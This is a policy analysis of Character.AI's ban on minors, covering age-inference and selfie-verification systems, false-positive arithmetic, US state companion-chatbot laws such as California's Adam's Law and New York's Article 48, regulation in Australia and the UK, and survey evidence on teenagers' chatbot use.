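When Character.AI announced its ban, it promised a new system that would sort users into age brackets, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The system first infers whether a user is 18 or older. For users classified as adults, nothing happens, and they may never know they were checked. Users classified as minors can dispute the result with a selfie through Persona. Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie fails, PiunikaWeb reports.

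In this sequence, the selfie and document checks mostly help wrongly flagged adults regain access. They can't catch a minor whom the initial inference missed, because that minor is never asked to complete them. However accurate Persona is, those minors can keep chatting, and any whom the later checks mistake for adults add to their number.

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the phase-out began in the United States on 24 November 2025. Even there, users got the new checks gradually. Some found a verification option in their settings, while others did not, perhaps because the software had already classed them as adults.

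Complaints from adults began before the deadline. Cubbins, in PiunikaWeb, described adults who received notices that they would lose character chats within a week but could find no way to verify their age. One, a paying subscriber born in 2007, had already turned 18. Others logged out, cleared their data and updated the app, but the verification option still didn't appear. The company told users placed in the wrong age bracket to file a support ticket.

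Some of these adults may not have been flagged. Cubbins noted that the notice might have been a blanket reminder, and that a user who could chat for two hours without a time-out had probably not been flagged. The posts are good evidence that the rollout confused people, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Inference would be expected to misclassify someone like the 18-year-old subscriber, since the same behaviour a few months earlier would have been a minor's.

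### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI uses a similar sequence on ChatGPT, but flagged users face milder consequences. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* reports that in September 2025 the company said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom and might ask for ID in some cases or countries. In January 2026 it said it would automatically move accounts that seemed to belong to minors into an under-18 version. That version reduces exposure to sexual, romantic or violent role-play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and content promoting unhealthy dieting, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. An adult placed in it by mistake can restore full access with a selfie through Persona.

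An adult whom OpenAI wrongly flags as a minor still has a working assistant, whereas on Character.AI the same adult loses open-ended chat, the main reason to use the platform. OpenAI can therefore flag users more freely. This fits its stated policy, reported by Android Authority, of defaulting to the under-18 version when the system can't tell a user's age.

Common Sense Media's test, published on 8 October 2026, suggests that the system flags users much less readily in practice. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed the start of puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing permission and lifts from their parents. They also said outright that they were 13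 and in middle school.

None of the accounts moved to the teen version, and ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age. Yet its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and repeated the correct age. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see such replies may assume that the teen protections are on.

The test covered a small number of accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, over one week. OpenAI's system also weighs an account's age and pattern of use, so it may catch a real teenager after months of activity. The test can't show what share of minors the system misses, and it didn't look at how many adults the system flags. But a direct statement of age is about as strong a signal as a conversation can contain. If a week of such statements doesn't trigger even a request for a selfie, the system still relies mainly on a typed birthdate for new accounts.

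Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter limits on chatbots, which is a reason to read its verdicts with some care. But OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors, and the institute that ran the test receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, according to Stieber.

### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. About 10% of Character.AI's American accounts have a declared age under 18, although the true share of minors is probably higher because some declare an adult age.

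The check catches 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also wrongly flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. The proportion is this high because adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults produces many errors.

The company could adjust the threshold. The middle row below is the example just given. The other two rows, also invented, show a more lenient and a stricter threshold for the same kind of check.

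| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |

Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one catches 5,000 more minors but also wrongly flags 45,000 more adults. A company that earns money from adults will be reluctant to do this, especially if flagged users lose access to the product. Chat platforms therefore have a commercial reason to choose a lenient threshold, and outsiders can't tell which one they chose unless they test it or the company publishes its error rates.

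Appeals change the numbers again. Suppose everyone flagged in the middle row takes a selfie test with a challenge age of 25, and 5% of the flagged minors pass. Those 4,500 minors return to the platform, bringing the total there to 14,500. If the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults were all 20 years old, an algorithm like Idemia's would require about 40,000 of them to show a document. Some would refuse and leave, so the fall in the platform's user numbers would include adults as well as minors.

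### Minors who pass as adults

Some minors get past an age check by giving a false birthdate, using an older person's account, face or document, or appearing to be in a country where the checks don't yet apply. Others do nothing deliberate after signing up, but the platform's age inference mistakes them for adults, which leaves them just as exposed to the chatbot.

Even if these minors are few, they matter because they get the adult version. eSafety reports that, until the ban, Character.AI gave users it knew to be under 18 a separate model with extra guardrails, stricter filters on harmful topics and a narrower choice of characters. The adult version also filters explicit material, but less strictly, and it lets users chat with characters they design themselves, within certain limits.

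Before the ban, 15-year-olds who gave their real age could use a filtered version of the chatbot, and lying got them a looser one. Now those who give their real age get no open-ended chat at all, so they have more to gain by lying, especially if they are very attached to a character. If minors can still get into the adult version, the ban could move some of them from safer chats to riskier ones on the same platform.

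The effect on exposure depends on how much the missed minors chat. In the example, the first step misses 10% of minors. If they chat as much as other minors did before the ban, they account for 10% of the earlier hours and, at a relative risk of 1.2, contribute 0.12 to exposure. If they chat three times as much as the average minor, they account for 30% of the hours and contribute 0.36, even though the check catches the same number of minors.

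It isn't clear whether age checks are more likely to catch heavy users or miss them. Heavy users give the platform more evidence for inferring their age, which should make them easier to catch. But they also have more reason to appeal, borrow someone's identity or open a new account with no history. A company would show much better how well its check worked if it reported the share of minors' earlier chat time it had removed, as well as the number of accounts.

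No published test or survey appears to measure how many minors still chat on Character.AI after the ban. eSafety gives no count of Australian minors who got past the checks. Its survey figure for children who have used adults-only apps covers any past use, so it can't show what happened after a particular restriction. Common Sense Media's result for ChatGPT doesn't apply to Character.AI either, because Character.AI infers age with a different system and a different threshold.

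## Which services the companion-chatbot laws reach

Character.AI chose to impose its ban, and its competitors did not have to do the same. A law can bind the whole market, including the services a banned teenager might move to. How well it prevents such moves depends on which products it covers and whether it can be enforced against small or foreign operators.

American states have written most of these laws. In February 2026, no state required chatbots to check every user's age up front, according to the AVPA (2026), a trade association of age-check suppliers. By the end of October, California and New York had enacted laws requiring companion services to determine which users are minors.

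### The first laws, in New York and California

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from Governor Hochul's office. The text reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law joins these three features with "and", so a chatbot that never asks about emotions unprompted arguably falls outside the definition. The law exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help.

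Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The duties are the same for users of every age. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and being able to sustain a relationship over many interactions (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions, which makes it slightly broader than New York's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot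 Legislation* points out.

SB 243 has three exemptions. The first covers bots used only for customer service, productivity, internal research and similar business purposes. The second covers video game characters that can talk only about the game. The third covers voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

Every operator must have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

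The duties toward minors are modest. Average daily use of Character.AI was well under three hours, so many users would never have seen the three-hour break reminder. The rule on sexual content covers images and direct suggestions that the minor engage in sexually explicit conduct, but it is unclear whether it covers a written sex scene between two characters. The duties apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, which favours operators that never ask about age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what counts as knowing may depend on the information an operator collects.

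### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California replaced those duties toward known minors with a much longer law, SB 1119. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

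The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets an operator benefit from not knowing a user's age. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

Under those protections, the operator must by default turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some latitude for users aged 16 and 17, and stop push notifications. It must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator also has to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A teenager could still direct a long fantasy story, but the chatbot would remember little of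 it from earlier conversations.

The two-hour limit covers only the chatbots one operator controls, so a teenager could spend two hours on each of three companies' apps without any company breaking the law.

An operator that excludes minors avoids nearly all of these requirements. It still has to determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it doesn't need parental controls, time limits or risk assessments for children. A ban like Character.AI's is probably the cheapest way for a small company to comply, so California's safety rules may lead to more bans.

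The law also requires independent child safety audits every two years, the first by 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI earned far less than that, so for several years the audits will mostly cover the makers of general-purpose assistants. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network complained during the debate of disproportionate costs for start-ups.

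Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The repeal of SB 243's duties toward known minors has no such delay. On a literal reading, an operator could drop the break reminders in January and wait six months to introduce the time limits. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

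### New York's ban on companion features

New York took a different approach in Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It prohibits operators from providing a dozen "unsafe" features to minors.

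Several of these features are close to the definition of a companion. With a minor, the chatbot must not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel emotions. It must not imply a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask about feelings except in direct response to a prompt. It must not use personal information the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Minors can keep using chatbots in New York, but a chatbot that complied fully could hardly play a character.

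Article 48 also requires operators to use an approved method to determine that a user is not a minor before offering these features, so an operator breaks the law if it offers them to a 40-year-old without checking. A user's own statement counts only if the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer at least two methods, one of which either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. If a proper check misses a 16-year-old, the operator is probably not liable, because the law protects only users whom the operator actually knows to be minors.

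Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. In the same report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. For instance, it's hard to say whether a chatbot telling a student that an essay is good counts as flattery.

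A second New York law, the Safe by Design Act, also takes effect on 1 January. According to Ungovr, it requires social media, gaming and messaging platforms likely to attract minors to turn off AI companion features for minors by default.

### The other state laws

Ten more states passed companion laws in 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them with the first New York and California laws and finds that all twelve require disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for users who mention suicide. The laws differ much more in what they require for minors. The table adds the two laws that California and New York signed after that comparison.

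| Main requirement for minors | Laws | In force |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general disclosure and crisis protocols | New York (Article 47) | November 2025 |
| | Rhode Island | 2027 |
| Protections once the operator knows, or in most of these states has reason to know, that a user is a minor | California (SB 243) | January 2026 |
| | Hawaii | 2026 |
| | Oregon, Washington | January 2027 |
| | Idaho, Nebraska | July 2027 |
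| | Iowa | 2027 |
| Age checks or estimates | Colorado, Georgia | 2027 |
| | New York (Article 48) | January 2027 |
| | California (Adam's Law), unless everyone gets child protections | January 2027, with most protections from July |
| No companions capable of listed harms | Connecticut | 2027 |

Most of the laws in the second group require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and techniques that keep children chatting. Washington's law, for example, bars a chatbot from imitating a romantic partnership with a minor, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These laws can make chatbot use safer for minors, but a minor who claims to be an adult may get none of the protection.

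Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age. Georgia's duty is narrower because it applies only where the check is proportionate to the risk of reaching features that may generate sexually explicit content. An app that reliably blocked such content might never have to estimate its users' ages.

Connecticut comes closest to barring minors from companion chatbots. A company may not offer one to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with a few exceptions. Because the test is what the chatbot could foreseeably do, an operator can't rely on having instructed it to avoid these interactions. A chatbot that improvises freely in character would have trouble meeting this test.

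The laws also define chatbots differently. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while the others mostly require human-like features and a continuing relationship. Ambrose, who opposes most age checks and bans, warns that such a patchwork will complicate compliance without protecting children well. The broad definitions deal better with displacement, because a teenager who leaves a companion for an assistant is still using a product that the law covers.

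### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would prohibit anyone under 18 from using AI companions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). By late summer, the House had passed the KIDS Act and a Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). None of the three bills appears to have become law as of December 2026.

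Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. But the order listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Babwah Brennen suggests that this may have encouraged states to concentrate on child safety.

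The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order doesn't override state law the way an act of Congress can. As of May 2026, the task force had taken no visible action, according to a presentation by the law firm FKKS (2026). The companion laws are therefore safer from federal intervention than most state AI laws, though Congress could still replace them with a weaker national standard.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

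Australia regulates chatbots based on what they can produce rather than whether they act as a friend. Its age-restricted material codes, which industry groups drafted and eSafety registered, have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. They cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Services likely to produce such material must check users' ages before giving them access to it, and breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes also apply to app stores.

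A 14-year-old could still spend five hours a day on a companion chatbot that avoided all of this material. In the exposure formula, the Australian codes lower the risk per hour on services that comply, but they don't directly limit the number of hours.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a larger gap. It covers services on which users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Character.AI falls into the first category because users publish characters for others. Ofcom, the regulator, has acknowledged that the act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks with one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would help against a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but they wouldn't cover a chatbot's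 absorbing friendship with a child if it was legal.

### Five hard cases

Companies and courts will have to apply these definitions to products that legislators may not have considered. Courts have had little time to interpret the companion-chatbot laws, so the answers below are based on the laws' wording and how lawyers interpret it.

SB 243 probably applies to ChatGPT when a teenager asks it to play a jealous boyfriend every evening, because the law defines companion chatbots by their capabilities and exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concludes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law applies. Crowell & Moring, another firm, warned before the bill became law that it might cover virtual assistants and website chatbots. Adam's Law uses the same definition and is named after a ChatGPT user, so it probably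 covers ChatGPT too.

It is less clear whether New York's Article 47 covers ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is primarily designed and marketed for research and efficiency, or that it doesn't ask about feelings unprompted. But a legal commentary on Mondaq interprets the law as covering chatbots that merely act as companions. From January, Article 48 removes most of the doubt because it covers tools that nobody designed or marketed as companions, as The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes. Under any of these laws, OpenAI would be liable as the operator. If a start-up built a companion on OpenAI's model, the start-up would be the obvious defendant because it offers the chatbot to users.

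California exempts a video game character, such as an innkeeper, that talks only about the game. The exemption no longer applies if the innkeeper can discuss the player's depression or chat about school, and the company offering the game becomes an operator if the character can also sustain a relationship. New York's Article 48 has no exemption for games. Read literally, it would prevent an AI-driven knight from claiming to be human and afraid of dragons when talking to a 15-year-old. A separate, stricter California law imposes a four-year ban on selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

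As written, California's SB 243 and New York's Article 48 cover a companion site that one person runs from another country. SB 243 applies to any "person" who makes a companion platform available to a user in California, with no minimum size and no requirement to be based there. Article 48 expressly allows action against people outside New York if the user is in the state. The person running the site would be liable, with penalties in New York of up to $25,000 per violation.

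Civil penalties may be hard to collect, because the operator may be anonymous and have no assets in the United States, and a foreign court may not enforce an American penalty. Neither California's nor New York's companion law requires internet providers to block sites that don't comply. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service or payment firms to stop dealing with it, but only if the Online Safety Act covers the service.

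Front ends are harder still to classify. A front end holds the characters and the conversation, while a model that the user chooses, often from a different company, generates the replies. The definitions assume a single system that does both, but here nobody supplies both parts. SB 243 may cover hosted front ends anyway, because it places duties on anyone who offers a "platform that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", which describes them fairly well. Adam's Law instead defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot itself available, and the developer of a front end could argue that it supplies only an interface to one.

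The model company might be liable instead, but it could reply that it sells text generation and never saw a character. New York's Article 48 makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid responsibility, but this wouldn't apply to a front end and a model company that are independent of each other. The case against a front end's developer is even weaker when people download and run the software themselves.

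A model file offered for download is almost certainly outside the companion laws. The file has no interface and can't converse until someone runs it with other software. New York's statutes define an AI model as a component of an information system, and they regulate the finished system, the companion. Whoever runs the model as a service for others becomes the operator. A 16-year-old who runs it on a laptop is its only user, and Article 48 doesn't protect users who are acting as operators. On that reading, nobody is liable.

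The laws therefore reach assistants fairly well, and assistants are the substitute most children already use. In theory, the laws also reach small foreign apps. They barely reach software that a teenager could run at home, and a stricter age rule for operators wouldn't change that.

### Checks at the app store or on the device

Laws in Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama require app stores to establish an account holder's age and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas's law is in force while an appeal continues, because the Supreme Court refused on 6 July 2026 to block it, according to the law blog Inside Privacy (2026). In 2027, Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January, Utah's main provisions on 6 May and Louisiana's law on 1 July.

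California, Colorado and Illinois instead make the operating system responsible for telling apps a user's age bracket. A parent enters the child's age when setting up the child's phone or computer. Adam's Law relies on the signal from California's version, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), according to a press release on the California State Senate site. These laws don't require parents to approve downloads, and they still rely on a typed-in age, though a parent enters it rather than the child.

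Either approach reaches thousands of apps through a handful of companies. Apple and Google have offices, assets and lawyers in the United States, while the developer of an obscure companion app may have none. If a child's account needs a parent's consent for every download, the store can withhold that app even if its developer doesn't know about Texas law. An age signal from the operating system is weaker in this respect because, like the device flag that Ambrose proposes, it works only if the developer acts on it.

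The laws differ in how soon these checks reach current users. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), Utah's and Alabama's laws cover existing accounts as well as new ones, unlike the other app-store laws. Elsewhere, a teenager who already has an account with an adult's birthdate may avoid the check for years. Colorado's law, for example, starts in July 2028 and gives operating system companies until January 2029 to ask the ages of people whose devices were already set up.

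Websites are the main gap. Under California's act, an app requests the user's age bracket when the user downloads and launches it, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Someone who opens a companion in a web browser doesn't need to download any app other than the browser. A girl whose father refuses to approve an app could search for its name and start chatting a minute later, if the service has a website that admits her.

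Adam's Law partly fills this gap. If an operator can't get the signal, it must determine the user's age by the method in California's law on addictive social media feeds, or treat every user as a child. That should work for a company like Character.AI, which has a website as well as an app. But the duty again falls on the website's operator, so the anonymous foreign site still avoids the law in practice.

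### Enforcement so far

Authorities have mostly used older laws, and mostly against well-known companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults. When Article 47 took effect, Governor Hochul sent companion companies an open letter about their new duties. Neither New York nor California appears to have used its companion law against a small operator yet.

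The clearest example of a penalty against a smaller company is in Italy. The country's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023 and fined the app's American maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks. The authority acted under European privacy law, which applies whether or not a service counts as a companion chatbot. Chub AI, one of the small services that eSafety had questioned, withdrew from Australia.

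Both companies were easy enough to identify that a regulator could write to them. SB 243 also lets injured users sue, which could matter more for small apps than enforcement by a busy attorney general. A California family could claim at least $1,000 per violation from the owner of an anonymous companion site, but it would first have to identify the owner.

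## What usage figures show since the ban

No published survey appears to have measured minors' companion use in the same way before and after November 2025. Researchers have asked different children different questions, and their headline figures range from 8% to 72%, with much of that gap due to what each survey counted. The figures give a fair idea of how many children the ban could have affected, but they are weak evidence of what those children did next.

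### Before the ban

The highest figure comes from a survey for Common Sense Media. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, reported that 72% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. The survey covered 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), about two thirds came from a panel recruited by random sampling and the rest from an online panel that was not randomly recruited.

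The teenagers first read a definition that compared companions to digital friends or characters, named Character.AI and Replika, and noted that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi has suggested that the results may be slightly inflated if teenagers counted any chatbot, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. The answers give her suggestion some support, since 46% of the teenagers said they used or saw companions as "a tool or program", while 33% reported any social or relationship use. Those uses included practising conversation (18%), emotional support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%).

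Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages between 25 September and 9 October 2025, a few weeks before Character.AI announced the ban. Its report, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% used chatbots of any kind, including about three in ten who used them daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23%, while 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

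Pew's 9% figure for Character.AI is the best available baseline for the ban because it covers the restricted service itself and dates from just before the restriction. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found 12% for emotional support, even though their headline figure for companions is eight times Pew's figure for Character.AI.

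### Since the ban

eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 treated companions as a separate kind of product, which is the main reason its figures (8% ever, 4% in the past four weeks) are so low. The regulator estimates that 8% represents about 200,000 of the country's 2.5 million children in that age group. By comparison, 66% had used an assistant or a companion in the past four weeks.

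Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026, in the earlier of two surveys it ran with that age group that spring. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% had used an AI chatbot. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. When children named the AI tool they used most, 40% chose ChatGPT and 24% chose Google's products. Character.AI was not among the leading answers, but it could still have had many occasional users because each child named only one tool.

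The later survey asked 1,211 children about their free time, excluding schoolwork, between 29 April and 11 May. It counted chatbots and companions as one category, which 77% of teenagers and 49% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used. Portfolio's *Már a 11 évesek több mint fele kipróbálta az AI-t* (2026) reports daily use of 16% among teenagers and 10% among the younger group.

JED, an American mental health foundation, surveyed more than 5,500 students between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that spans the start of the ban. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly a third used it for advice about relationships or problems. The students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in JED's programmes, so they may differ from American students in general.

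| Survey | Who and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, ages 13–17, April–May 2025 | Companions, including assistants used as companions | 72% ever, 13% daily |
| Pew Research Center | US, ages 13–17, September–October 2025 | Character.AI | 9% |
| JED | US students, October 2025–April 2026 | Talking to AI for companionship | More than 10% |
| eSafety | Australia, ages 10–17, 2026 | Companion products | 8% ever, 4% in four weeks |
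| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or problems with any AI | 37% of AI users, ever |
| Portfolio, on Common Sense Media's later survey | US, ages 13–17, April–May 2026 | Chatbots and companions in free time | 77% ever, 16% daily |

### Why the figures differ

Usage figures differ most depending on whether they count the products children use or what they use chatbots for. eSafety measured both among the same children. Only 8% had used a companion product, but about 43% had used some kind of chatbot for what the regulator calls companion-type purposes, which include asking ChatGPT about a sore knee. About 17% of all the children had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or the challenges in their lives.

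JED's results vary in the same way. In October 2026, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported from the foundation's survey that nearly two thirds of students used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. JED's own preview of its findings had put companionship at little more than one in ten. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether he will pass chemistry belongs in the larger group but probably not in the smaller one. (The two accounts also differ on overall use, with four in five students using some type of AI in the preview and 90% using a chatbot in NPR's report, so the foundation may have analysed the data differently for each.)

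How recently or often a child must have used a chatbot to be counted matters almost as much. Robb and Mann's figure drops from 72% to 13% when it includes only daily users. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of AI users had ever discussed their feelings with AI, but only 13% did so at least weekly, which is about 11% of all the children surveyed. The weekly figure is much more useful for measuring exposure, because an "ever" figure permanently includes any child who once tried a companion for ten minutes.

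Some surveys also leave out children who don't use chatbots. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) found that 51% of the teenagers surveyed used chatbots daily, but the survey included only teenagers who already used them. If 64% of all teenagers use chatbots, as Pew found, then about 33% of all teenagers use them daily, which is close to Pew's own figure of three in ten.

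Survey results vary much less when researchers ask about a named product. In Pew's survey, 9% of the Americans had used Character.AI, compared with 5% of the Australians in eSafety's. The Australian sample included 10- to 12-year-olds, who were below the platform's minimum age, which might explain part of the difference. Probably between 5% and 10% of teenagers in these two countries had used Character.AI before the ban, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to how many the ban affected.

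### Whether use has changed

A figure for children who have ever used a companion chatbot can't show whether a ban worked. A 15-year-old who left Character.AI in November 2025 will still count as having used it in a 2027 survey. The figure would fall only slowly, as older users turned 18 and younger children who had never used the platform entered the sample. eSafety's figure for use in the past four weeks could show a change, but the regulator hasn't published an equivalent from before the ban. Half of the children who had tried a companion hadn't used one recently. Some may have stopped because of the ban, but others may have lost interest long before it.

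Common Sense Media surveyed teenagers before and after the ban but changed the question. In 2025, 13% of teenagers used companions daily. In 2026, 16% used chatbots or companions daily in their free time. The 2026 category is wider because it also includes teenagers who use chatbots for other things, such as making pictures. Since it should still include nearly everyone who uses companions daily, daily companion use in spring 2026 was probably no higher than about 16% of teenagers and could have been far lower. The figures are therefore consistent with a steep fall, no change or a slight rise.

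If JED recorded the date of each answer, it could use its existing data to compare students who responded in October with those who responded the following spring. The comparison would work only if the same kinds of schools took part in both periods, and any difference could also reflect the rapid growth of AI use over the winter.

None of these surveys reports tracking the same minors before and after the ban, so they can't distinguish teenagers who stopped using chatbots from those who moved to another service. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its March survey in later years with new groups of children, which would show trends across the population but not what individual Character.AI users did.

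The samples are also too small to detect movement to little-used apps. In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children (about eight) had used Chub AI and 0.3% (about six) had used Nomi. If Chub AI's share doubled in another survey of the same size, the increase would be about eight children, which could be due to chance.

### How long children spend

Time spent matters more than the number of users, but even less information about it is public. The best comparison is between children's own reports and a company's records. In Common Sense Media's later survey, children who had used AI the day before reported spending about an hour on it, teenagers and younger children alike (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in October 2026, put teenagers' average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day (The Korea Times,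 *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

The two figures can both be right. A teenager who used ChatGPT for an hour one day in four would average 15 minutes a day, and the survey covers every chatbot, whereas OpenAI counts only its own. But OpenAI's average probably covers only the accounts it recognises as teenagers', and its age prediction missed testers who told ChatGPT they were 13. A company that wants to show moderate teenage use also has some reason to prefer an average, which hides the heaviest users. OpenAI added that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row, but so many teenagers use it that this could still be a large number of people.

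Character.AI users averaged 75 minutes to two hours a day by the company's own figures, at least five times OpenAI's average for teenagers. The ban therefore looks more important than the number of users suggests. Among 1,000 American teenagers who match Pew's results, 590 would use ChatGPT and 90 would use Character.AI. At 15 minutes a day each, the ChatGPT users would total about 148 hours. At 75 minutes each, the Character.AI users would total about 113 hours, nearly all of it in conversation with characters. Both totals are too high, because OpenAI's average is below 15 minutes and many of the 90 had surely tried Character.AI only once or twice. Character.AI's average also includes adults. Even so, a service with less than a sixth of ChatGPT's teenage users could have accounted for much of the time that American teenagers spent with companions.

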